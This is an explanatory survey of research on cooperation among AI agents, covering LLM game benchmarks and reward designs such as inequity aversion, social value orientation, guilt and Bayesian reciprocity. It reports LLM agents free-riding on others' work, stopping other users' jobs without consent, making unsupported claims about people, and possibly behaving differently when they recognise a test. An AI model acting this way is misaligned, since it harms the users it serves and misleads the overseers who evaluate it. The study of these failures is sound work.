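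The spread in results is partly due to the experimental design. The strongest models played only scripted partners, with one trial for each combination of game and partner, while the smaller models also played each other. But different partners cannot explain GPT-5 Nano's result, because it defected almost every time even after a partner had cooperated.

A new model may cooperate much more or much less than its developer's previous one. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. A firm that upgraded an agent's model would therefore have to retest the agent's cooperativeness.

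### Paying a fair share whatever the stakes

A model may cooperate often without understanding when cooperation is worthwhile. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* with a collective-risk dilemma, a game economists use to study climate negotiations. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, a catastrophe wipes out all their savings with probability p.

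If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 units and is certain to keep the other 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40(1 − p) units on average, where p is the risk of losing everything. At a risk of 10%, that average is 36 units, so the group does better by paying nothing. At 90% it is only 4, so the group does much better by reaching the target. The two options give the same average payoff at a risk of 50%.

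Huynh and colleagues had six copies of each of five models play at eleven risk levels from 0 to 100%. Four of the five models contributed roughly the fair share at every risk level above zero. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people reached the target in half their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

At zero risk, there is no catastrophe to prevent and paying helps nobody, yet only GPT-5.6 Luna kept its money. Great caution might explain paying at low risk, since the catastrophe leaves a player with nothing, but it can't explain paying at zero risk.

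| Model | Paid at zero risk | Paid at zero risk, own payoff stated as the goal | Games reaching the target | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 100% | 5.0 |

The last two columns cover all eleven risk levels, over which the best possible payoff averages 25.5. Grok 4.20 reached the target every time but did worst because it kept contributing after the pool was full. Qwen3-235B contributed steadily for nine rounds and then usually stopped in the tenth, which wasted its earlier contributions.

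The second column of payments comes from games in which the prompt said that only the player's own cash mattered. That sentence stopped most of the pointless payments, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went back to paying the full fair share as soon as the risk reached 10%. In separate questions, these two models and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified the more profitable strategy at each risk level. Their answers changed with the risk, but their payments barely did. Like GPT-4 in Battle of the Sexes, they did not use information in play that they could give when asked.

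Always paying exactly the fair share can also fail when a group mixes different models. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never missed the target. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of them with Qwen3-235B, the group reached the target in 11 of 30 games. One missing payment in the last round was enough to make the group fall short.

Within any one group, agents that contribute less end up with more. Huynh and colleagues simulated agents copying whichever model was earning more. In a population of six, where everyone plays in the same group, copying favoured Qwen3-235B. At 90% risk, the models selected this way reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a population of thirty with shuffled groups, copying favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. Competition between agents can therefore reward free-riding when the same few agents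 keep meeting, but it does not always do so.

### When the profitable choice is the wrong one

The games so far gave the models no moral reason to cooperate. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) added one. In one scenario, the agent runs a company that competes with a rival to sell a language model, and each month it chooses whether to train on data that violates users' privacy. With 100 new users to win, each company gets 50 if both respect privacy. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and its rival gets 25. If both violate it, a scandal leaves them with 30 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but defecting also violates the privacy of people who are not players.

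In a second scenario, two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In a third, two manufacturers choose between a cheap household cleaner that harms the environment and a safe one. Backmann and colleagues also wrote each scenario as a public goods game. For comparison, they ran both games without a moral story. The agents received no explicit goal.

The moral context raised cooperation in all nine models, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o's cooperation rate rose from 20% to 68%, while its payoff fell from 80% to 32% of the range available to it. Qwen3-235B's cooperation rate rose from 0% to 8%. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 76%. Every model cooperated less when a low payoff could end the game early. The models date from early 2025 or before, and cooperation has shifted so much between generations since then that the ranking is probably a poor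 guide to how their successors behave.

The score counts every act of cooperation as moral, even with a partner that always defects. Half the scripted partners always defected, so an agent that copied its partner would score about 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored close to this, at 56%, and matched its partner's last move more often than any other model. GPT-4o-mini scored 76%, so it must have cooperated at least half the time with partners that never did.

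Whether that is admirable depends on who gets hurt. If a business partner breaks a contract, there is a case for no longer honouring it, but a rival's abuse of its users' privacy does not excuse a company for doing the same to its own users. Yet most of the models cooperated most in the contract scenario and least in the privacy scenario. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the models responded to the relationship between the players, who were partners in the contract scenario and competitors in the privacy scenario. If so, their choices depended more on the other player than on the people outside the game.

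### Learning to free-ride

Unlike these experiments, *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to find out how their world works. It hides some of the rules in harder versions of two games from the training experiments, the river game Cleanup and the orchard game Commons Harvest. In Cleanup, for instance, an agent must discover which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste, and there are more than 57 million possible sets of rules.

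Eight models, including GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each played in teams of five copies of itself. The agents could not talk to each other. Each team had five trials of up to 400 steps under the same hidden rules, and the agents carried notes from one trial to the next.

To measure how widely a team shared the work, Guo and colleagues calculated an effective number of cleaners, 1/Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is agent i's share of the cleaning. The number is 5 if five agents contribute equally, and 2.5 if one does 60% of the work and the other four do 10% each. It fell over the five trials for nearly every model. A drop can mean that agents are free-riding, or that the team has found its best cleaners. The Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 teams kept both their cleaning and their earnings high, which is consistent with the second explanation. But the teams of both GPT-6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash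 cleaned less in later trials and earned less. One agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

In the orchard game, no team kept the trees producing apples for a full trial, much as agents in GovSim, an earlier simulation, often used up a shared resource. Claude Opus 5.5 agents recognized that they should let apples regrow, and their orchard lasted much longer than those of the other models. From the third trial on, though, nearly all of them concluded that restraint was pointless because the others would strip the trees anyway. Agents defected out of greed in the river game and out of fear in the orchard game, the two motives that Leibo and colleagues separated.

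Guo and colleagues then put five different models in one team. By the river, Claude Opus 5.5 did most of the cleaning and noted that another agent never cleaned. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's own, but Claude earned far less than it had among its copies. In the orchard, Claude stopped limiting its harvest, and the apples ran out as fast as they had for the other models. One cooperative agent could keep the river clean, but it couldn't protect the orchard from four others. The study used only three sets of hidden rules per game, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact ranking of the models.

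### One agent per user

People will mostly encounter these dilemmas in shared calendars and budgets. Earlier benchmarks such as GovSim and CoopEval score payoffs in a game, whereas *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measures whether users get what they asked for. Its 77 scenarios cover four settings in which users' requests compete for one resource. It compares a team with one agent per user to a single coordinator agent that serves everyone.

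In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget of AI computing that is too small for all their jobs. In the second, four programmers each want a fix merged before a software release. In the third, urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, and every caller has a separate agent, for a total of 17 to 52 agents. The table gives results for two Claude models whose agents could message each other. The first two rows show the share of the best possible value that the agents achieved, and the third shows how often an urgent patient got a timely appointment and the patient they displaced got a new one.

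| Setting | Opus 5, agent per user | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, agent per user | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software release | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip for which one user had made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

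Selfishness explains little of how the agents behaved. The most common failure under the computing budget was doing nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. The GPT and Qwen agents were more aggressive, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 agents never did this. But runs with interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, because at least one agent had set priorities.

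Among the personal assistants, the special request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order. That agent received it before ordering in only 47 to 67% of cases, because the software delivered messages between the agent's turns. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% when the cases were rerun unchanged.

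Some of the teams' behaviour would be a problem even without competing requests. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs, an agent made a claim about somebody that its information did not support, for example while arranging a shared booking. Claude Opus 5 judged these claims, including those made by its own teams, and nobody checked its verdicts against human judgments.

Simple fixes worked well, but each setting needed different ones. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told agents to book a same-day visit without offering alternatives, to act on information relayed by another caller, and to finish booking before ending the call. Success rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, both higher than their coordinators' rates. In the computing-budget setting, a team leader with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size. More communication did not reliably help. Opus 5's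 clinic teams succeeded 81% of the time without direct messages, compared with 69.5% with them, although they could still read shared patient notes.

Comparing the agents with a coordinator does not isolate the effect of divided loyalty, because the coordinator also sees every request and never waits for a message. Agents can fail together even when they share a goal. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes two models that did worse on programming tasks together than one did alone.

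Similar agents can also slow each other down even when their interests don't conflict. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 GPT agents a tip about which road to take. When they added one sentence warning that others might follow the tip, nearly all the agents took the same road. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, though any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people took the emptier road and averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents.

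### Do toy games say anything about deployed agents?

The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that researchers are unlikely to learn much from another study using the prisoner's dilemma. Simple games are too far from real settings, and in complicated games it is hard to tell an uncooperative agent from one that reasons badly. The Foundation adds that current agents react strongly to framing and pursue goals too weakly for their choices to reveal much intent. They may also behave differently when they recognize a test.

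The evidence on whether framing changes models' behaviour is mixed. In *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, Lorè and Heydari give an example where it did. When the prompt described a single-round prisoner's dilemma as a matter between friends, GPT-4 treated the lack of a second round as a reason to cooperate, since it would have no chance to repair the friendship. But paraphrasing the prompt moved Backmann and colleagues' morality scores by only 1.8 percentage points on average, and four of Huynh and colleagues' five models barely reacted to rewording. Behaviour changed when the prompt included new content, such as a stated goal, a contract or a warning about other drivers. Designers therefore shouldn't expect a result from one game to hold in a different situation, though it may hold when the same game is reworded.

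Huynh and colleagues' results strongly support the point about weak goals. An agent that pays to prevent a catastrophe with zero probability isn't showing concern for the group, and a benchmark that counted its payments as cooperation would be falsely reassuring. This behavior may be changing as models improve. Claude Opus 5.5 worked out how the orchard regrew and limited its harvest, but stopped doing so when it saw no return. If earlier models cooperated partly because they had not worked out which actions would benefit them most, more capable models may cooperate less.

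*Worse Together* partly solves the problem of complexity. Its coordinator is the same model working on the same requests, so the coordinator's score shows roughly how well the model can do the task without having to deal with other agents. The study can also be roughly compared with the toy games. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most cooperative model in Affonso's games, Opus 5 never stopped another user's job, and Opus 5.5 cleaned the river for everyone. These are different versions, so the match is only suggestive, but simple games may capture something real about a model's disposition. They are a poor guide to results, since the considerate Opus 5 teams still achieved only 30% of the possible value under the computing budget. All of these experiments are simulations, so the models may have behaved differently because they recognized a test.

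The Foundation would rather measure agents' properties one at a time and learn how each affects interactions between agents. Candidates include spite, keeping commitments even when doing so hurts the agent, and being easy to exploit. Researchers can test a single property with many small, varied tasks, some of which a model might not recognize as tests. The Foundation admits that this approach could fail if it defines an important property badly or leaves one out.

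Another difficulty is that an agent's restraint can depend on its partners. In the orchard, Claude Opus 5.5 was restrained among its own copies and greedy among other models, so a single restraint score could not have predicted both results. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a later version of the proposal, therefore adds properties that appear only in relation to other agents. Measuring these requires going back to testing agents together, with partners as varied as those they will meet in use.

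## Do human social preferences make learning agents cooperate?

A designer can add a motive for cooperating to an agent's reward instead of relying on a game's payoffs or a released model's existing behavior. Economists and psychologists have measured several candidate motives in people by what they give up for others. These motives, called social preferences, are stable concerns for how others fare. A well-known example is inequity aversion, the dislike of unequal outcomes.

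### The experiments behind inequity aversion

*A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) set out to explain experimental results that seemed to contradict each other. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. A rejection leaves both with nothing, so a selfish responder should accept any offer above zero. In experiments, 60 to 80% of proposers offered between 40 and 50% of the money, only 3% offered less than 20%, and responders often rejected low offers.

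People looked much more selfish in other games. When nine proposers competed for one responder, they outbid each other until the responder got everything. In public goods games, 73% of players contributed nothing in the last round. But when players in one experiment could pay to fine each other, about 80% contributed everything they had.

Fehr and Schmidt argued that some people are selfish and others dislike inequity, and that the rules of the game determine which group shapes the outcome. For two players with payoffs x₁ and x₂, they wrote the first player's utility as

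U₁ = x₁ − α max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

The weight α applies when the player is behind, and β when the player is ahead. With more than two players, the formula averages the gaps between the player and each of the others. Someone with β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to a poorer partner. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that α is at least as large as β, because people mind being behind more than being ahead.

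In the ultimatum game, a responder with α = 1 who is offered a quarter of the money gets a utility of 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 by accepting and 0 by rejecting, and so rejects. When proposers compete, no single proposer can prevent an unequal outcome, so even one who dislikes inequity does better by outbidding the rest.

### From a dilemma to a problem of trust

The formula changes the prisoner's dilemma. This table shows the agent's utility under the formula, using the earlier payoffs (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one defects, 4 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator).

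| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | −4α |
| Agent defects | 4 − 4β | 1 |

Cooperating with a cooperative partner is better once β exceeds 1/4, but defecting against a defector is better whatever the weights are. Two agents with β above 1/4 have no reason to exploit each other, but each needs to trust that the other will cooperate. An agent that simply values its partner's payoff will cooperate even with defectors if it values that payoff enough.

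An agent with β above 1/4 is also worse off if it exploits a partner that always cooperates, whereas the language models trained with Advantage Alignment had no reason to avoid exploiting such a partner.

How much trust an agent needs depends on both weights. If it expects its partner to cooperate with probability p, cooperating is better when

p > (1 + 4α) / (4α + 4β)

Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, pooled 289 estimates of these weights from 40 articles and found averages of 0.467 for α and 0.331 for β. A person with exactly those weights would cooperate only if about 90% sure that the partner would too. With the same β and no aversion to being behind (α = 0), 76% would be enough. Although the average β is above 1/4, the offers that Fehr and Schmidt reviewed suggest that about 30% of people have a β under 0.235, and these people would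 defect whatever they expected the partner to do.

Letting one player move first removes much of the uncertainty. If the second player has β above 1/4 and sees the first player's choice, it will copy that choice. Even a selfish first player who knows this should cooperate, since that earns 3 instead of 1. Fehr and Schmidt cite experiments in which people who moved first cooperated much more often than people who chose simultaneously.

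Trust is harder to sustain in larger groups. In the earlier public goods game, each coin paid in returns half a coin to each of four players. Fehr and Schmidt prove that if even one player has a β below one half, the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. The others would dislike falling behind the free-rider too much to contribute. If players can fine each other, one player with a strong enough aversion to being behind may be able to keep everyone contributing.

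### Guilt and envy in Cleanup and Harvest

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) turned the formula into an intrinsic reward for learning agents. The paper loosely calls the two terms "guilt" (aversion to being ahead) and "envy" (aversion to being behind).

The original formula compares final payoffs, whereas agents in a grid game earn rewards at different moments. If one agent eats an apple now and another eats one a step later, a step-by-step comparison would put each of them ahead in turn. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave every agent a running total that fades over time:

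e(t) = γλ e(t − 1) + r(t)

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, and γλ is a number below 1 that sets how quickly old rewards fade. If γλ is 0.9, an apple eaten ten steps ago counts for about a third of an apple. At every step, each agent received its ordinary reward minus the envy and guilt penalties, calculated from these totals. Every agent could see all the totals.

Groups of five agents played Cleanup, the river game, and Harvest, an orchard game much like Commons Harvest. In both games, an agent could also give up 1 point to fire a beam that took 50 points from its target.

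Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups where all five agents had the guilt term, two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group collected far more apples than ordinary learners did. Hughes and colleagues explain that cleaning is the quickest way for an agent to reduce its lead, because it creates apples for others to eat. Envy did not help, because an envious agent can fine those who are ahead, but they do not learn to clean from being fined.

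In Harvest, envy helped a lot and guilt helped only slightly. An agent that over-harvests pulls ahead immediately, so envious agents fine it as it does the damage. One envious agent among five was enough to keep the orchard going. This matches Fehr and Schmidt's result for groups with fines. In Cleanup, most of the group had to feel guilt, which matches their result for groups without fines.

The timing of the penalties seems to explain much of their benefit. Ordinary learners struggle to connect eating an apple now with an empty orchard hundreds of steps later, and the penalties turn that distant loss into an immediate one. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared.

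However, getting cooperation through envy can sacrifice a lot of reward, because a single fine cancels the value of 50 apples. Envy can also be purely destructive. In a simple two-player test, envious agents pressed a button that removed a richer partner's apples, for no gain of their own. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, gave seven agents the same kind of inequity-averse reward in a similar orchard game, and the group's final total was −1,935. The agents had nearly stopped harvesting or were firing at one another. The success of envy in Harvest therefore depends heavily on the details of the game and the training.

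### Aiming for a share of the reward

Social value orientation, a measure from social psychology, describes how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, expressed it as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

An agent's angle is 0° if it takes everything, 45° if the split is equal, and 90° if it gets nothing while others earn. Each agent has a target angle and loses w points for every unit of difference between its actual angle and the target.

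Suppose the penalty per degree, w, exceeds 1/45. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with a target of 45° cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, much as an inequity-averse agent does. An agent with a target of 90° cooperates with everyone, which makes it as exploitable as an agent can be. It comes closest to its target when a defector exploits it.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In some populations every agent had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The table shows the group's total reward and its equality, where 1 means everyone earned the same.

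| Population | HarvestPatch reward | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup reward | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The altruistic populations produced a lot but shared it very unequally. Even when every agent favors rewards for the others, some agents have to collect the apples. Most agents did the work that benefited the group, while a few specialized in collecting the rewards.

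McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps, and the median return was higher in the mixed populations, at 27.8 compared with 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 compared with 4.2 in Cleanup. But the best mixed populations had an average target of 75°, and no uniform population was trained at that angle, so the difference in returns could come from the higher average rather than the variety. At 45°, where the averages match, mixing made little difference. A wider spread of targets was associated with slightly higher median returns in HarvestPatch when the average was high, but not clearly in Cleanup. The results support strong concern for others combined with some self-interest more than they support diversity itself.

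Within the two mixed populations they examined closely, agents with higher targets cooperated more. They more often left the last apple in a patch, kept their distance from other harvesters, and went to clean the river while there were still apples to eat. Mixed groups may also make useful training partners. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, found that agents that learned to respond to such groups did better with unfamiliar partners in some situations.

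### When simulated guilt spreads

Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable", because they achieved cooperation only when the rest of the group was guilty too. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2025, Journal of the Royal Society Interface) tests one possible remedy, which is to make guilt conditional on the partner. In this paper, guilt is a penalty that an agent incurs after defecting, rather than a dislike of being ahead.

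The agents played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in which a cooperating agent lost 1 point and its partner gained 2 or 4. Each agent followed one of six fixed rules. Two were to always cooperate and to always defect, both without guilt. Agents following the other four began by defecting and could then incur guilt. Some switched to cooperating for the remaining rounds, while others took a penalty and kept defecting. Non-social guilt carried this penalty regardless of the partner. Agents with social guilt took it only if the partner was guilty too, but they also lost points for checking.

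Agents tended to copy the rules of those who scored higher. Guilt could spread only if it took at least about as many points from an agent as cooperating did. If it took fewer, agents did better by accepting the loss and continuing to defect. The points lost to checking also had to be few. When cooperation gave the partner 2 points, agents with social guilt had an advantage over plain defectors only if the points lost to guilt plus eleven times the points lost to checking stayed below 9.

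When everyone could meet everyone, only social guilt spread. Agents with non-social guilt started cooperating with unrepentant defectors, who exploited them. When guilt lowered payoffs too much, unconditional cooperators, who lost nothing to guilt, replaced the guilty agents, and defectors then exploited the cooperators. Cooperation peaked when guilt lowered an agent's payoff about as much as cooperating did.

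Guilt did better when agents met only their neighbours. On a grid where each agent had four neighbours, social guilt dominated at guilt costs from about 1 to 8, if the cost of checking was low and cooperation gave the partner 2 points. Non-social guilt could also survive, especially in networks with a few highly connected agents, because guilt-prone agents clustered together and had less contact with defectors. When cooperation gave the partner 4 points, unconditional cooperators often took over the grid, so guilt was not always necessary for cooperation.

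These agents were simple programs that neither learned from experience nor defected by mistake, and "feeling guilty" meant that the software subtracted points from an agent's score. None of the rules let an agent display guilt without losing points, although a dishonest firm would have a strong incentive to build an agent that did. The study shows when a guilt-like rule can survive competition from selfish ones, but it did not test whether a learning agent would acquire such a rule. It also suggests that if firms copy whichever agents earn most, agents with unconditional guilt will tend to disappear from open markets.

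### Choosing the weights

Fehr and Schmidt showed that a single rough distribution of α and β fits people's behaviour in several different games. Designers of artificial agents have instead tuned the weights to suit the game. Hughes and colleagues tried a range of values and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05, far from the human averages. Because a running total counts the same apple over many steps, the two scales are not directly comparable, and a designer cannot simply copy the human numbers into an agent.

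A weight that works in tuning can also fail when training is repeated. Mohamed and colleagues chose weights using three training runs and then tested them in eight new ones. In one case, they chose a small weight on others' rewards because it had been enough in the tuning runs, but in the new runs the agents reached only about half the best possible result.

Both Hughes and colleagues and McKee and colleagues suggest letting an evolutionary process select the weights. This would replace the designer's guesses, but if selection favours the agents that individually earn most, it may remove the concern for others that the designer wanted, a problem seen in the guilt simulations. Selecting whole groups by their results would avoid this if the measure includes how the rewards are shared.

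### Comparing rewards between agents

Inequity aversion assumes that an agent knows what others earn and that their rewards are comparable to its own. Both assumptions are doubtful outside a simulation. A competitor's agent is unlikely to report its rewards, and 10 points may represent a large success for one agent but a routine sale for another.

Mohamed and colleagues address the first problem by having each agent learn to predict its own reward from what happens to it. The agent then applies that prediction to what it observes happening to others, to estimate the reward it would have received in their place. This method still needs access to the other agents' observations and actions during training.

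Mohamed and colleagues tested agents that use predicted rewards in Escape Room, a game in which at least three of five agents must each give up 1 point to pull a lever so that the others can leave and earn 10 points each. Ordinary learners never pulled it. The best agents using predicted rewards reached the maximum total of 17, as did agents that saw the true rewards, but the same agents pulled the lever in every episode. When the researchers added a record of past earnings so that agents would share the losses, the total fell to about a quarter of the maximum.

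In Cleanup, predicted rewards led to a fairer outcome than true ones. The most productive agents with access to true rewards were purely benevolent and collected 1,530 apples. The two poorest of the five did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing, much like the split among McKee and colleagues' altruists. Inequity-averse agents using predicted rewards collected about 12% fewer apples, but they split both the cleaning and the apples roughly equally.

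The improvement came largely from a forecast of future earnings. An agent that has just eaten looks much better off than one that is cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner. Mohamed and colleagues think this apparent gap is why inequity-averse agents with true rewards and a strong guilt penalty stopped eating altogether. But when agents could see only part of the map, the forecast showed gaps that did not exist, and cooperation among the inequity-averse agents collapsed.

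When agents' payoffs differ in scale, a fairness motive can become a reason to defect. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two prisoners, one of whom has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If this prisoner betrays a silent partner, the betrayer serves five years and the partner serves three. Comparing their sentences would make the betrayer seem like the one treated unfairly.

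They found a similar problem in Harvest when half of the ten agents earned 0.5 points per apple and the other half 1.5. With inequity aversion, the low earners incurred such large penalties for being behind that they stopped moving. With social value orientation, they aimed their beams at the high earners. Demir and colleagues corrected this by measuring each agent's running total against its own lowest and highest totals so far:

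scaled total = (e − lowest e) / (highest e − lowest e)

They also gave agents with more influence over the game a stronger social motive, and had agents pass on what they knew about others instead of letting them see every total. Low and high earners then cooperated at similar rates, and the orchard lasted longer. But the scaling can hide real deprivation, because an agent that has only ever had access to a few apples counts as doing very well when it gets those few.

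Predicting rewards does not solve the problem of scale either. When Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth twice as much to two of the five agents in Cleanup, those two ate about as many apples as the others and ended with twice the reward. No training method they tried led the agents to divide the apples according to how much each agent valued them.

The designer also has to decide whom an agent compares itself with. Fehr and Schmidt used the other players in the experiment, but said the right comparison group outside the laboratory is an empirical question. If two pricing agents compared themselves only with each other, and not with their customers, they could share a cartel's profits equally and incur no inequity penalty.

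Finally, people respond to intentions as well as outcomes. Fehr and Schmidt describe an ultimatum experiment in which either the proposer or a random device made the offer. Some responders rejected unequal offers in both cases, but they demanded more when a person had chosen the offer. Fehr and Schmidt argue that α can stand in for the wish to punish bad intentions, as long as the offers in a game are deliberate. An agent with a fixed α would respond to an unequal offer in the same way whether a person or a random device had made it.

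## What does a model of other minds add, with machines and with people?

An agent needs theory of mind to tell a stingy partner from an unlucky one, because it has to infer what the partner intended. Such inferences could help the agent decide whom to cooperate with. They could also help it work with new partners, including humans.

### Why copying moves fails when the game changes

Copying a partner's last move, as tit-for-tat does, works only as long as each move keeps the same effect. Suppose the agents of two firms choose between options A and B every week. Choosing A lends the other firm a delivery van this week, but undercuts its prices next week. If one agent chooses A this week and the other copies it next week, the second agent harms the firm that helped its own.

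Qi and Vul (2020), in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, ran a simulated tournament with seven agents. One played tit-for-tat. The other six maximized their own payoff plus λ times their partner's, where λ was 0 for selfish agents, 1 for altruists and −1 for spiteful ones. One agent of each kind assumed that its partner would choose at random. The other had a simple theory of mind, which estimated the partner's λ from its past choices and used the estimate to predict its next choice. Every pair played 100 rounds, and the types that earned most then spread through a simulated population.

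When every round was a prisoner's dilemma with new payoffs, tit-for-tat took over the population. When the rounds could be any symmetric game with two options, it quickly lost ground to selfish agents. When Qi and Vul also allowed asymmetric games, tit-for-tat earned no more than an agent choosing at random, and the selfish agent with theory of mind took over.

Theory of mind helped the agent win here but did not produce any cooperation. The agent predicted its partners well but gave their payoffs no weight. It also considered only the current round, so it had no reason to help a partner who might return the favour later.

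### The Bayesian Reciprocator

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, combined this kind of inference with a motive to cooperate. Their agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, values another agent's payoff to the extent that it believes the other agent does likewise. Its utility is

Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σ Bᵢⱼ Rⱼ

where Rᵢ is agent i's own payoff, Rⱼ is the payoff of another agent j, and the sum covers all the other agents. Bᵢⱼ is the probability, in agent i's estimate, that agent j has this same utility function. Two Reciprocators that are certain of each other give both payoffs equal weight. A Reciprocator that is certain its partner is selfish ignores the partner's payoff.

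Suppose an agent can either keep a point or give it up so that its partner gains 3. Giving is worth −1 + 3B, where B is the agent's confidence in its partner, so the agent gives whenever B is above one third. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues start B at 0.5, so the agent begins by giving. The agent is willing to give up more as B rises. At 0.5 it will give up at most half a point for each point its partner gains, and at 0.95 almost a whole point.

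The agent revises B with Bayes' rule, which compares how likely each type of partner was to make the move that the agent saw. As a simplified example, suppose that reciprocators cooperate 90% of the time and everyone else 20% of the time. After one cooperative move, the belief is

B = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

and a second cooperative move raises it to about 0.95. If the partner then defects, B falls to about 0.72, and the agent keeps giving. If the partner had defected on its very first move, B would have dropped from 0.5 to 0.11, and the agent would have stopped. Tit-for-tat retaliates in both cases. The Reciprocator treats a lapse by a proven partner as a probable mistake, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare this to the weight people place on first impressions.

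The full model calculates which action each type of partner would choose in the game at hand, with a small chance of error, rather than using fixed rates. The predicted action also depends on what the partner believed at the time. If Alice keeps her point in the first exchange, Bob infers that she is probably selfish. If she keeps it after Bob has kept his, she may be selfish or a Reciprocator responding to him. If she gives even though Bob kept his point, she is probably an unconditional altruist.

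To judge Alice's move, then, Bob needs to know what she believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on without end. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues cut this regress short by giving each pair a single shared set of beliefs, the ones an outsider would form after seeing everything that both of them saw. (Virtual bargaining avoids the regress differently, by asking what the players would agree to if they could talk.)

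### How the Reciprocator fared in tournaments

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built a generator that produces a new game for every interaction, with two or three players and varying options, costs and benefits. No option has a label such as "cooperate", so agents cannot use tit-for-tat. Populations of ten agents mixed Reciprocators with selfish agents and unconditional altruists. Agents occasionally switched type, usually to one that had earned more.

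Selfish agents won when each pair had one or two interactions. With three or more, the Reciprocator became the most common type. With nine interactions, it outcompeted selfish agents as long as fewer than 30% of moves were errors. It also beat an inequity-averse agent that tried to keep its total payoff level with its partner's.

The same agent worked without modification when nobody met the same partner twice but others could watch. Cooperation in this setting relies on indirect reciprocity, which means helping those known to have helped others. It survived when more than 20% of moves were errors, but selfish agents took over once observers misread 7.5% of what they saw. Misreadings do more damage because each agent assumes that the others saw the same thing, so their beliefs diverge without any of them noticing.

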